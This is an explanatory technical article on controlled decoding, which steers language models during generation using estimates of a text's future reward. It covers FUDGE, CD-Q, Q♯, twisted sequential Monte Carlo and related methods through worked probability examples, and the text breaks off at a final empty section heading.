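# Controlled decoding with estimates of the future: how it steers language models and what it costs

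## How a language model writes, and where decoding can steer it

Controlled decoding is a family of methods for steering a language model while it writes, without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. A second model, usually a smaller one, uses the text so far to estimate how well the finished text is likely to meet a target, such as a tone, a safety standard or a correct answer. The procedure then favours continuations with better estimates. Researchers have used such methods to keep passages on topic, make translations more formal and bring chatbot answers closer to human preferences.

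### From probabilities to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. For example, "unhelpful" might be split into "un", "help" and "ful". The prefix is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. Given a prefix, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The soup was" it might give "hot" 0.5, "cold" 0.3 and "excellent" 0.2. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens chosen at each step gives the probability of the whole text.

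Decoding is the procedure that turns the probabilities into words. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability, so three runs in ten would continue with "cold". Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "hot".

Greedy decoding can miss a more probable text because it ignores what follows each choice. Suppose that "hot" leads to many different continuations, the most likely being "and" at 0.4, while "cold" leads to a full stop with probability 0.8. Then "hot and" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and "cold." has 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Beam search can avoid this mistake by keeping several partial texts at each step. It extends each of them, ranks all the extensions by probability and keeps only the best few, a number called the beam width. With a width of two, it keeps both "hot" and "cold" after the first step and finds "cold." at the second. With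 a width of one, beam search is the same as greedy decoding.

All three procedures consult only the base model, the language model that someone wants to steer. Any target has to come from elsewhere.

### Scoring what comes out

A reward model is a common way to state a target. It gives a complete text a numerical score for how good it is. Developers often train one on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better answer. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, did this with a public set of conversations from the AI company Anthropic to score helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward can also be a plain formula, such as log(length / 1,024), with the answer's length in tokens, which they used in another experiment.

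The simplest use of a reward is best-of-K, which samples K complete texts and keeps the one with the highest score. If four reviews of the soup score 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, best-of-4 returns the second. The method works with any base model that can produce samples, but it must generate all K texts in full before choosing one.

KL divergence, a common measure of the side effects of steering, measures how far the steered model's output distribution has moved from the base model's. At each step, it is the average of the natural logarithm of each possible token's steered probability divided by its original probability, weighted by the steered probabilities. If steering towards a kind review raises the probability of "excellent" from 0.2 to 0.6 and halves the probabilities of the other two words, the KL divergence at that step is about 0.38. With no steering it is zero. The KL divergence for a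 whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. Mudgal and colleagues treat this total as a proxy for lost capability and for over-optimization, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure falls. They compared models only at totals below 10, because steered models show marked signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives every token in a text a probability of one in forty, the text has a perplexity of 40. Researchers use perplexity as a rough measure of fluency, treating lower scores as more fluent. But fluent text can have high perplexity. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) had language models complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets and measured the results with GPT, an early OpenAI model. The unsteered model's lines had an average perplexity of 44.3,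 compared with 333.8 for Shakespeare's own. Text that isn't fluent can also have low perplexity, because repetition is predictable. In a second task, a crude steering method that often kept repeating its topic words got a better perplexity than the unsteered model (33.8 against 37.1), but human readers rated its fluency 2.5 out of 5.

### Three places to intervene

Someone who wants different behaviour from a language model can write a better prompt, train the weights or steer the decoding. The choice depends a lot on what access they have to the model.

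Prompting has the fewest requirements, since anyone who can send text to a model can ask it to be formal and change the request a minute later. Training has the most, since it takes access to the weights, the computing power to update them, and examples or a reward to learn from. The trained model then runs at its ordinary speed, which Mudgal and colleagues count as the main advantage of methods that update the weights. They count the lack of configurability as the main drawback, since a new balance between two goals may mean another round of training. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that fine-tuning a model of 1 or 7 billion parameters is often feasible when fine-tuning one of 70 billion is not, and proposes training a small model to guide the large one.

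Steering during decoding sits between the two. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it usually needs the base model's next-token probabilities, or the raw scores behind them (logits), at every step. Yang and Klein count this modest requirement among the advantages of their method, because someone can swap in a larger base model without retraining the guide, as long as the new model and the guide split text into the same tokens. With a service that returns only finished text, a user could still run best-of-K but couldn't adjust each token.

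Latent space manipulation also leaves the weights fixed, but it needs much deeper access to the model. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists it beside prompting and decoding algorithms as a way to influence a model during use. The best-known early example is PPLM, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues built on OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). At each step, PPLM calculates how the model's internal activations would have to change for a small classifier to detect more of the desired topic or sentiment, then shifts them slightly in that direction. This requires gradients from inside the network, which the public interface to GPT-3 did not provide when Yang and Klein wrote in 2021.

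*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) points out that methods which sample candidates from the base model and choose among them can do no better than the best candidate they sample. This limit applies however much access to the model a method has.

### What a text is, and what it is likely to become

A reward model scores finished texts, but during decoding only a prefix exists. A decoding method can score that prefix as it stands or by the text it is likely to become.

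Suppose the goal is a favourable film review and the text so far reads "I expected to hate this film". That sentence is negative, so a method that scores only the text so far would steer away from it. But reviews that open this way often go on to admit that the writer was wrong, so a method that predicts the score of the finished review might well steer towards it. The two scores converge as the text nears its end, when there is little left to predict.

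In the standard example, Yang and Klein used their method, FUDGE, to steer GPT-2 to continue the words "The issue focused on" with text about space, a topic they defined by a list of words. A small classifier predicted, from the text so far, whether each listed word would appear later. The steered model wrote about "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". "Earth" was on the list but "ship" was not, so a method that rewards only listed words would not have favored "ship". Yang and Klein attribute the choice to how easily a mysterious ship leads to a mention of Earth.

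It is one sample, and they chose it for display. Another of their examples has a stricter target and shows the planning more clearly. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "fear", with a second line of exactly ten syllables. After seven syllables it could have written "clear", which rhymes but would have been only the eighth syllable. It wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth. A score that only checked whether the next word rhymed would have favoured "clear" at the eighth syllable.

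The forecast always depends on how the text will be continued. The usual definition comes from reinforcement learning (the study of how to choose actions that lead to later rewards) and has the base model continue the text without steering. Mudgal and colleagues define the value of a prefix as the average reward of the finished texts that the base model would write from there. The steering rule then multiplies each candidate token's original probability by a factor that grows with the forecast for that token.

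### Where the idea came from

Before 2021 the usual way to steer through output probabilities was weighted decoding, which adds a bonus or penalty to each candidate word's score according to features of that word. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) tried to make a chatbot ask more questions by raising the scores of words such as "how", "what" and "who", along with the question mark. Because the method scored individual words and not whether the whole sentence was a question, strong settings could produce "What???????", and a negative setting could discourage harmless statements like "I'm learning how to knit".

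Dathathri and colleagues used weighted decoding as a baseline for PPLM. Human annotators judged 35.7% of the weighted decoding passages to be on topic, against 47.8% for PPLM. For sentiment, the figures were 18.9% and 61.1%. This version of PPLM had some advantage because it also picked the best of several samples. Even so, weighted decoding's sentiment result was poor, since the unsteered model reached 19.3% in a separate comparison. Dathathri and colleagues explain the topic result by saying that weighted decoding raises the probability of only the words on its list, not of related words outside it.

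Yang and Klein cite both papers for the view that weighted decoding had performed poorly, but the results were more mixed. See and colleagues called it a useful technique with particular weaknesses. They chose it to reduce repetition, where it improved human ratings on every aspect of conversation they measured. It works for repetition because a repeated phrase can be detected as the model writes it, so scoring the present text is enough.

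Forecasting was in use before 2021. In *Learning to Decode for Future Success*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017) trained a model to predict a property of the finished text from a prefix, and added its prediction to the score of each candidate token. One such property was length. When ordinary beam search was required to answer "come on pollyanna let's go" in twenty tokens, it wrote "come on let's go" and repeated "go" to fill the remaining tokens. With a forecast of how many tokens were still to come, the model produced a full sentence about being taken home and getting ice cream. Also in 2017, He and colleagues added a similar forecast to beam search for translation, according to *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* (2021).

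FUDGE brought forecasting to large pretrained models in a simple form. Its "future discriminator" is a yes-or-no classifier trained on prefixes, each labelled by whether the complete text had the desired attribute. In Yang and Klein's tests, FUDGE beat a weighted-decoding baseline on topic control by a wide margin.

From 2023 onwards, papers mostly used the terms of reinforcement learning. In a paper circulated that year and published in 2024, Mudgal and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no attribute with any numerical reward, including one learned from human preferences, and called the forecasting model a prefix scorer. The approach is still in use. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes a value function that re-ranks the base model's top candidate tokens by expected future reward. FUDGE saved computation in the same way in 2021 by scoring only the 200 most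 likely tokens.

### One object, several names

Several research traditions developed this forecasting model under different names. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024), which approaches the model from statistics, connects most of them. Its "twist functions" are what Mudgal and colleagues call prefix scorers and what FUDGE's classifier learns, and they play the role of the critic in reinforcement learning.

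| Name | Who uses it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Value function, critic | Li and colleagues | Reinforcement learning |
| Future discriminator | Yang and Klein | Text classification |
| Prefix scorer | Mudgal and colleagues | Controlled decoding itself |
| Twist function | Zhao and colleagues | Sequential Monte Carlo, a sampling method in statistics |

These names all refer to a function that takes a prefix and returns a forecast, but the quantity it forecasts can differ. Mudgal and colleagues' scorer estimates the expected reward, which is the average over the possible endings. In the version of Zhao and colleagues' framework that matches preference training, the logarithm of the twist function, suitably rescaled, is a soft value. A soft value is calculated from the average of the exponentials of the rewards, so it gives more weight than the expected reward does to rare endings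 that score very well.

The term "process verifier" comes from work on mathematical reasoning, and its meaning varies. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) use it for a model that assesses partial texts. They formalize it as a value function, which they consider the most principled of several options. In other work, the term means a process reward model, which marks each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. These marks assess only the text written so far, so a step can be marked correct even if it does not help reach a solution.

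## The formula that turns a forecast of the finished text into next-token probabilities

Steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on the kind of target. If a text can only meet or miss the target, the factor follows from the rules of probability. If the target is a reward, the factor depends on what the steering should maximize, and two reasonable choices give different factors.

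### A target that a text meets or misses

Suppose that a translation model has written "Do you" and the finished sentence should be formal. The base model gives "want" a probability of 0.60, "prefer" 0.39 and "require" 0.01. Suppose also that, if the base model went on writing without steering, the sentence would turn out formal 20% of the time after "want", 50% after "prefer" and 90% after "require". (Yang and Klein illustrate FUDGE with a similar choice between "want" and "prefer".)

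If the base model finishes the sentence 1,000 times, it writes "want" 600 times, and 120 of those sentences are formal. It writes "prefer" 390 times, 195 of them in formal sentences, and "require" 10 times, 9 of them in formal sentences. Of the 324 formal sentences, 37% continue with "want", 60% with "prefer" and 3% with "require". A steered model that uses these three probabilities chooses its next word just as the base model does in the sentences that come out formal.

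The general formula comes from writing one probability in two ways. The chance that the model writes a given token and also meets the target is P(token) × P(target | token), where the bar means "given". It is also P(target) × P(token | target). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(target) gives Bayes' rule:

P(token | target) = P(token) × P(target | token) / P(target)

Every probability here also depends on the prefix. The base model supplies P(token), and the prefix scorer supplies P(target | token). The denominator, 0.324 in the example, is the same for every token, so a program can ignore it. The program multiplies the other two numbers for each token, then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

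"Require" leads to a formal sentence more often than the other two words, but it stays rare because the base model seldom writes it. Its probability rises by a factor of 0.9 / 0.324, or about 2.8. No token's probability could rise by a factor of more than 1 / 0.324, or about 3.1, because the chance of a formal sentence can't exceed one.

Applying the rule at every step also gives whole texts the correct probabilities. Each token's factor is the chance of success after that token divided by the chance before it. Multiplying these factors along the text cancels the intermediate chances and leaves the last chance divided by the first. The last chance is one for a formal sentence and zero for an informal one, so formal sentences keep their original proportions to each other and informal ones never appear.

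Rejection sampling draws complete texts and throws away the failures. It gives the same result without a forecast, but Rohatgi and colleagues show that the number of drafts it needs can grow exponentially with length, even when no token's probability has to rise much. If steering never has to more than double a token's probability, rejection sampling may still need 2²⁰ drafts, or about a million, to get one text of 20 tokens. With an exact forecast, a similar procedure that accepts or rejects each token needs only about two tries per token.

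In practice, programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, which makes it easy to combine targets. For their Shakespeare couplets, Yang and Klein trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence, and added all three log-probabilities to the base model's. The sum is correct only if the three properties are independent given the text so far, which they assumed was roughly true. They note that multiplying a predictor's output by a constant would strengthen the control, but the result would no longer follow Bayes' rule, so they left the constant at one.

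### A target with a score

A reward has no success or failure to condition on. Someone who wants high rewards from a model that still writes much as it did before has to say how much of one is worth how much of the other. Mudgal and colleagues do this for one token at a time. Let p(z) be the base model's probability for token z, π(z) the steered probability, and V(z) the expected reward once z has joined the prefix. They look for the π that maximizes

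λ × (average of V under π) − (KL divergence of π from p)

where λ is the steering strength. (Their version also subtracts the value of the current prefix from the average, which doesn't change the answer because it is the same for every π.)

The solution takes three steps:

1. Write the KL divergence out in full. The objective becomes the sum, over all tokens, of π(z) × [λV(z) − log(π(z) / p(z))].
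2. Since λV(z) is the logarithm of exp(λV(z)), the bracket is the logarithm of p(z) × exp(λV(z)) / π(z).
3. Let q(z) be p(z) × exp(λV(z)), divided by its total over all tokens so that it adds up to one. The objective is now the logarithm of that total minus the KL divergence of π from q.

The total doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the only best choice is to set π equal to q. This is Theorem 2.1 of Mudgal and colleagues, which gives the optimal steered probability as proportional to p(z) × exp(λV(z)). At a strength of λ = 4, if one token's expected reward is 0.1 higher than another's, steering multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by exp(0.4), or about 1.5.

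The theorem is correct for its objective, but the objective covers only the next token. V(z) is the average reward if the base model writes everything after z without steering, whereas in practice the method keeps steering until the text ends. The objective therefore leaves out the extra reward and extra KL divergence from later steering.

An objective for the whole text includes both. It is λ times the average reward of the finished texts, minus the KL divergence for the text as a whole. DPO and PPO, two common methods of training a model's weights on human preferences, aim at this objective. The same three steps solve it, with complete texts in place of tokens, so that each text's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(λ × reward). To get the probability of a next token, add up the probabilities of all the texts that begin with the prefix and that token. The result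 is proportional to

p(z) × (average of exp(λ × reward) over the base model's endings)

The soft value is the logarithm of that average, divided by λ. Written with the soft value, the rule for whole texts has the same form as Theorem 2.1, p(z) × exp(λ × value). The only difference is that Mudgal and colleagues average before taking the exponential, not after.

Bayes' rule is a special case of the soft rule. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is safe, and the strength is one, then exp(reward) is that probability, and its average is the chance that the finished text will be safe. Mudgal and colleagues give this kind of reward as an example, but their own rule averages the logarithms before taking the exponential. Suppose a token leads equally often to endings with safety probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies the token's probability by the average, 0.5,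 while their rule multiplies it by 0.3.

### When the average hides a good ending

Suppose two tokens are equally likely and both have an expected reward of 0.5. The safe token always leads to a reward of 0.5. The risky token leads to a reward of 0 or 1 with equal chance, depending on the base model's next choice. At a strength of 4, the expected-reward rule multiplies both probabilities by exp(2), which leaves them at 50% each after normalization. The soft rule also multiplies the safe token's probability by exp(2), about 7.4, but multiplies the risky token's by the average of exp(0) and exp(4), about 27.8. The risky token ends up with a probability of 27.8 / (27.8 + 7.4), or 79%.

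The risky token's advantage is justified because steering also applies to the next choice, where a strength of 4 raises the chance of the good ending from 50% to 98%. This brings the expected reward to 0.98, with a KL divergence of 0.60 from the base model. Dividing the divergence by the strength and subtracting the result from the expected reward gives 0.83, which is the risky token's soft value. The soft value is thus the highest expected reward that steering can achieve from a prefix after subtracting this penalty for drifting from the base model.

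| At strength 4 | Expected-reward rule | Soft-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the risky token | 50% | 79% |
| Average reward | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| KL divergence for the whole text | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Average reward minus KL divergence / 4 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The soft rule gets more reward and drifts further, but it still scores higher after the drift is penalized at the agreed rate. At a strength of 1, the two rules give similar results, since the soft rule gives the risky token a probability of only 53%. If steering stopped after the first token, the risky token would have no advantage, because the base model would then pick the bad ending half the time.

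*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that the expected-reward rule and the soft rule can lead to very different rewards. In its example, the base model first goes left or right. Going left always earns 0.1, while going right earns 1 with a probability of 0.05 and otherwise nothing, so its expected reward is only 0.05. As the steering strength grows without limit, the expected-reward rule always goes left and earns 0.1, whereas the soft rule always goes right and then steers to the reward of 1.

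This failure occurs at high strength. If the base model is equally likely to go left or right, the soft rule is also slightly more likely to go left at a strength of 1, but at a strength of 4 it goes right 71% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also use the example to argue that the expected-reward rule can end up further from the base model than the soft rule while getting less reward. They give the limiting KL divergence as log(1 / base probability of left) for the expected-reward rule and log(1 / base probability of right) for the soft rule. These formulas count only the first choice. After going right, the soft rule must also pick an ending that the base model picks one time in twenty, which adds log 20, or about 3.0, to its divergence. Their conclusion still holds, but only when the base model goes left less than a twentieth as often as it goes right.

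### The gap in practice

The proof shows that the expected-reward rule can fail badly, but it doesn't show that this happens often. Zhou and colleagues tested real models, comparing controlled decoding with their own method, Q♯, which steers by the soft value. They used two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems). Q♯ solved more problems in all four combinations of model and problem set, but by only 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points. The largest gap, on MATH, amounts to 11 of the 500 problems tested.

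The difference in drift was much larger. With the older Llama on GSM8K, controlled decoding raised accuracy from 69.1% to 77.8% at a KL divergence of 6.39, and Q♯ raised it to 78.4% at 2.65. With the newer Llama on MATH, the KL divergence was 26.8 for controlled decoding and 8.69 for Q♯. Controlled decoding was also more sensitive to the steering strength. As Zhou and colleagues increased it, the KL divergence rose sharply and accuracy eventually fell below that of the unsteered model.

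The formulas help explain this. In these problems the reward is one for a correct answer and zero otherwise, so a token with a higher chance of success has both a higher expected reward and a higher soft value. The two rules therefore always rank tokens in the same order and differ only in how strongly they favor the higher-ranked ones. If s is the chance of success and λ is the strength, the expected-reward rule multiplies a token's probability by exp(λs), and the soft rule multiplies it by 1 − s + s × exp(λ). At high strengths the soft factor becomes nearly proportional to s, as in Bayes' rule, so raising λ further hardly changes the token probabilities. Under the expected-reward rule, raising λ keeps increasing the preference for tokens with a higher chance of success, without limit.

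The two rules can give very different probabilities to the three words from the translation example. Zhou and colleagues ran Q♯ at a strength of 10 by default. At that strength, with a reward of one for a formal sentence, the soft rule gives "want", "prefer" and "require" the same 37%, 60% and 3% as before. The expected-reward rule gives them 3%, 40% and 57%, although the base model gives "require" only 1%.

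The experiments don't isolate the formula's effect, though. Zhou and colleagues list two other differences between the methods. Q♯ collects new training data while steering, and it learns the whole distribution of rewards instead of fitting a single number by squared error. When they used squared error in Q♯, accuracy on their validation problems fell by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH. Leaving out the second round of data collection lowered accuracy by a little over one point on each. These drops are about as large as Q♯'s whole lead in accuracy over controlled decoding.

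The choice of formula made little difference in another of their tests, where the model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. Ordinary training had taught it to pick the first step at random. Controlled decoding and Q♯ both corrected this and came close to perfect accuracy.

### The case for the simpler rule

In a remark after their theorem, Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that the per-token formulation is more restrictive than the whole-text one behind DPO and similar methods. They measured every method by reward and KL divergence over whole texts, but did not prove that the difference between the formulations is small. This measure favours controlled decoding's competitors, which directly optimize the trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

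Token-by-token steering achieved a better trade-off than DPO when the goal was longer answers, but it offered little improvement over the trained models when the goal was helpful and harmless answers. A blockwise version, which chooses among short continuations, did much better on the second goal. These experiments show that the simpler rule can compete with training, but they don't show how much worse it is than the optimal rule, because none of them included a scorer for the soft value.

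One practical advantage of the simpler rule is that the expected reward doesn't depend on the strength, so one scorer works for every setting. A soft value changes with the strength, so a scorer trained to output it directly at strength 4 would be wrong at strength 10. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by learning the distribution of rewards, from which a program can calculate the soft value at any strength.

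The expected values of two rewards also add up to the expected value of their total, whether or not the rewards are related. Mudgal and colleagues used this to combine a scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness with one for length, and to change the balance between them without retraining. Soft values add up in this way only when the two rewards are independent given the prefix.

### The same quantity in sequential Monte Carlo

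Statisticians reached the soft rule from a different problem, how to sample from a distribution that is hard to sample from directly. When applied to text, sequential Monte Carlo keeps several partial texts at once, extends each by a token and gives each a weight. It then draws a new set from them in proportion to the weights, so promising texts get copied and poor ones tend to disappear. The twist function helps set the weights before the texts are complete.

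Zhao and colleagues start from a target distribution in which each complete text has a probability proportional to p(text) × φ(text). Here φ can be any score that is never negative. For the sampling to be exact, each partial text must turn up as often as it does at the start of texts drawn from the target distribution. To find out how often that is, add up the target probabilities of all the texts that begin with it. The sum is proportional to

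p(prefix) × (average of φ over the base model's endings)

The twist function is the factor that multiplies p(prefix), so the optimal twist is the average of φ over the endings. If φ is one for a success and zero for a failure, the optimal twist is the chance of success in Bayes' rule. If φ is exp(λ × reward), the optimal twist is exp(λ × soft value). Rohatgi and colleagues use the same general formula, with a "tilt function" in place of φ, and treat the yes-or-no target and the reward as two cases of it.

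If the base model proposes the tokens, a partial text's weight at each step is its twist after the new token divided by its twist before that token. In the translation example, the weights are 0.62 for "want", 1.54 for "prefer" and 2.78 for "require", the same factors by which Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities. If the method instead draws its tokens from the steered probabilities and the twists are optimal, every partial text gets the same weight. Copying and discarding are then unnecessary, and a single partial text is enough.

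Zhao and colleagues note that if φ is the reward itself, the optimal twist, or forecast, is the expected reward. Exact sampling for that φ would multiply each token's probability by the expected reward. Mudgal and colleagues instead multiply the probability by the exponential of the expected reward, so their rule generally misses the whole-text optimum even when the scorer is perfect.

### What an exact result requires

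Bayes' rule and the soft rule are exact only with a perfect scorer or one whose errors cancel. If a scorer overstates every candidate's chance of success by the same factor, rescaling the probabilities removes that factor, but errors that differ between candidates change the output. A scorer that is perfect for one base model may also be wrong for another.

Calculating a perfect forecast directly would mean averaging over every possible ending. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ endings of 20 tokens. Some targets have shortcuts, but the exact calculation is typically intractable, according to Rohatgi and colleagues, so most methods train a model to approximate the forecast.

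Other shortcuts can also make the method inexact. Yang and Klein say that FUDGE can't guarantee its target, partly because its predictor is approximate and partly because it considers only 200 candidate tokens. For the couplets, they sampled from only the top ten. With a perfect predictor and the full vocabulary, every finished couplet would have met the target, but only 44% did.

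## How the future of a partial text is estimated and used

Most methods train a scorer in advance, but some compute the estimate while the base model is writing. The methods also differ in what they estimate and in which model is assumed to write the rest of the text.

### Labelling prefixes with the outcome

The most direct approach is to collect finished texts, label each one by how it turned out and give every prefix the same label. Yang and Klein trained FUDGE's classifiers this way. A ten-token sentence that ends up formal provides ten training examples, from its first token to the full sentence, all labelled "formal". For the Shakespeare couplets, they sampled 10 million texts from GPT-2, took short passages from them and cut up to ten syllables off the end of each. The passages contained almost no correct couplets, but each classifier had to learn only one property, such as metre or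 rhyme, and ordinary prose has examples of each.

The same prefix can appear with both labels, which is how the classifier learns a probability. Training adjusts it to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors. For each prefix the loss is

−log(B) if the finished text met the target, or −log(1 − B) if it did not

where B is the classifier's output. If "Do you" begins 1,000 sentences and 324 of them turn out formal, the total loss is lowest at B = 0.324, the true chance of success.

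Mudgal and colleagues use a squared-error loss for numerical rewards and call this version CD-FUDGE:

½ × (V(prefix) − reward of the finished text)²

The average of a set of rewards is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them, so the best possible V is the expected reward. Mudgal and colleagues prove, under some regularity assumptions, that training on these noisy labels converges to a stationary point of the ideal loss, which compares the scorer with the true expected rewards. At a stationary point, small changes to the scorer's weights no longer help, but a better scorer may still exist.

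The proof also assumes that the base model generated the training texts. If a developer trains the scorer on essays that people wrote, the scorer learns how people tend to finish an essay, which may differ from how the base model would finish it.

### Learning from the scorer's next prediction

The first approach labels each appearance of "Do you" with a single outcome, 0 or 1, which is a noisy estimate of the expected reward, 0.324. Mudgal and colleagues' other method, CD-Q, replaces the outcome with an average of the scorer's own estimates one token later. It relies on the fact that the expected reward of a prefix equals the average expected reward after the next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. In the translation example, that average is 0.60 × 0.2 + 0.39 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.324.

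The loss is ½ × (V(prefix) − v)², where

- v = the sum over all tokens z of p(z) × V(prefix + z), if the text is unfinished
- v = the reward, if the text has ended

The program treats v as a fixed number during each update, even though the same scorer produces it. At the start of training, only the labels for finished texts are informative. As the estimates for finished texts improve, they provide better labels for prefixes one token shorter, and so on back to the prompt. Errors spread backwards in the same way.

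CD-Q can learn from text from any source, because its labels average over the base model's next tokens no matter where the prefix came from. This averaging requires the base model's next-token probabilities throughout training.

When Mudgal and colleagues used CD-FUDGE and CD-Q to predict the length of finished responses, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier. On helpfulness and harmlessness the two scorers were about equal. CD-FUDGE picked the answer that people preferred 62.9% of the time, and CD-Q did so 63.1% of the time. The reward model that supplied their training labels picked the preferred answer 70.9% of the time. The scorers were judging complete answers, so the difficulty of forecasting can't explain this gap of about eight points. Mudgal and colleagues attributed it to noisy training data.

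The same idea works for soft values. Zhao and colleagues describe a loss that compares the logarithm of a prefix's twist with the logarithm of the average twist one token later. Their own contrastive method instead raises the twist on prefixes of texts from the target distribution and lowers it on prefixes from the distribution that the current twist defines. When the two distributions match, the changes cancel out.

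Texts from the target distribution are hard to find. If the base model meets the target often enough, rejection sampling can supply them. Otherwise, a program can draw a batch with the current twist and weight each text by its actual score. Zhao and colleagues chose this loss because it heavily penalizes a twist that gives too little probability to the openings of good texts. They hope this makes a search less likely to discard those openings.

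### Reusing the critic from reinforcement learning

PPO, the reinforcement learning method from the previous section, already trains a critic alongside the language model. The critic scores partial texts, which helps to judge whether a token turned out better or worse than expected. Developers usually discard the critic after training. In *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023), Liu, Cohen and colleagues propose keeping it to guide decoding.

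The critic learns by squared error to predict

final reward − β × (sum over the remaining tokens of log(trained probability / original probability))

where β sets the penalty for drifting from the original model. (PPO may also discount later terms, which this formula leaves out.) The trained model writes the rest of the text, so the critic is suited to steering that model and not the one it started from.

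Subtracting the penalty brings the critic close to a soft value, which accounts for drift in the same way. If PPO found the best possible model, the critic's target would be exactly the soft value at a steering strength of 1/β. A worse model gets less reward after the penalty, so its critic's target is lower.

### Splitting the reward into tokens

When developers train a reward model on pairs of answers, they usually minimize

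−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) turns a difference in reward into a probability. A difference of 1 means that the model expects people to prefer the first answer 73% of the time. This is the Bradley-Terry model of preferences.

*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) keeps this loss but uses a language model as the reward model. The reward of a text is the sum of log π_r(token) over its tokens, where π_r is the reward model's next-token probability. Training multiplies these sums by a constant and adjusts π_r so that preferred answers score higher than the others. To steer generation, a program multiplies p(z) by π_r(z)^(1/β). A single pass through the reward model scores every token in the vocabulary.

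Xu and colleagues prove that any reward can be put into this form without changing the preferences it predicts or the best distribution over whole texts. Exponentiating the reward and dividing by the total over all possible answers to the prompt gives a probability distribution, whose logarithm differs from the original reward only by a constant for each prompt. Such a constant affects neither the preferences nor the best distribution.

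However, the proof covers whole texts, while the sampling rule rescales the probabilities at every token. Even with a perfectly trained reward model, this rule can favour an opening just because more endings follow from it. Suppose the base model is equally likely to start with A or B. A has one ending, with exp(reward) = 2. B has two equally likely endings, with exp(reward) = 1 and 3. Both averages are 2, so with β = 1 the best whole-text distribution starts with A half the time. But π_r adds up the three values without weighting them by the base model's probabilities, which gives A 2/6 and B 4/6. The sampling rule then starts with B 67% of the time.

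### Simulating the rest of the text

A program can also estimate the future of a partial text by generating continuations. At each step, it takes a few candidate tokens, has a language model complete the text after each one and scores the completions with an ordinary reward model. In *Transfer Q*, Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) generate the completions with a model already trained towards the target, for example with DPO. They object that Mudgal and colleagues' scorer ignores later steering.

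The safe and risky tokens from the previous section show how much this matters. The safe token always leads to a reward of 0.5. If the base model continues from the risky token, the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table assumes a strength of 4, which corresponds to β = 1/4 for the trained model.

| What the estimate measures | Safe token | Risky token |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward if the base model finishes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
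| Soft value | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Expected reward if the trained model finishes | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Highest reward of any ending | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Chakraborty and colleagues use the third estimate. It corrects the base model's low estimates but goes further than the soft value, because it doesn't subtract the trained model's drift. Their stated ideal is the highest expected reward that any way of continuing could achieve. Since a continuation can use any token, this is the reward of the best possible ending, however unlikely. It would be a poor guide in practice, because almost any opening has some excellent ending.

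The method also multiplies the estimate by the next-token probabilities of the trained model, not the original model. So if it performs better than steering the original model, some of the improvement may come from the earlier training.

The available model may have been trained for a different reward, a case Chakraborty and colleagues call indirect transfer. The whole-text formula shows why such a model can still help. If training multiplied each text's original probability by exp(old reward / β), multiplying again by exp((new reward − old reward) / β) gives the probabilities for the new reward. The further apart the rewards are, the more the result depends on a few sampled texts with very large weights.

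*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses this estimator and calls it the most prominent approximation of its kind. Xu and colleagues object to the computation needed to complete a whole response for every candidate token.

### Asking a language model about the constraint

Tu, Yavuz and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation*, estimate the future with an existing language model and no further training. They put the constraint into words and measure how probable the model finds that description after the prefix:

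R = log P(description | prefix) / (number of tokens in the description)

If a sentence must contain four given words, the description is "This will be a sentence with these concepts: run team field drill". In another example, the sentence must mention snow. The base model gives "summer" a higher probability than "winter" as the next word, but "winter" makes the description more probable. Another version prompts the model with a yes-or-no question and uses log[P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))].

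The first version scores how well the description fits, not the chance that the finished text will meet the constraint. A vague description and a precise one can get very different scores for the same prefix. The scores can still rank candidates, but the steering strength needs tuning for each task.

Tu and colleagues tested the rankings on pairs of sentences, only one of which contained all the required words. The language models usually ranked complete sentences correctly. Accuracy fell sharply when they compared two prefixes that differed only in the last word, though many open models of the time got more than 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the fall may be due to the test itself, because the "wrong" prefix ended in a random word from the other sentence, and a writer could often still fit in the required words after it.

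### Can a reward model score a fragment?

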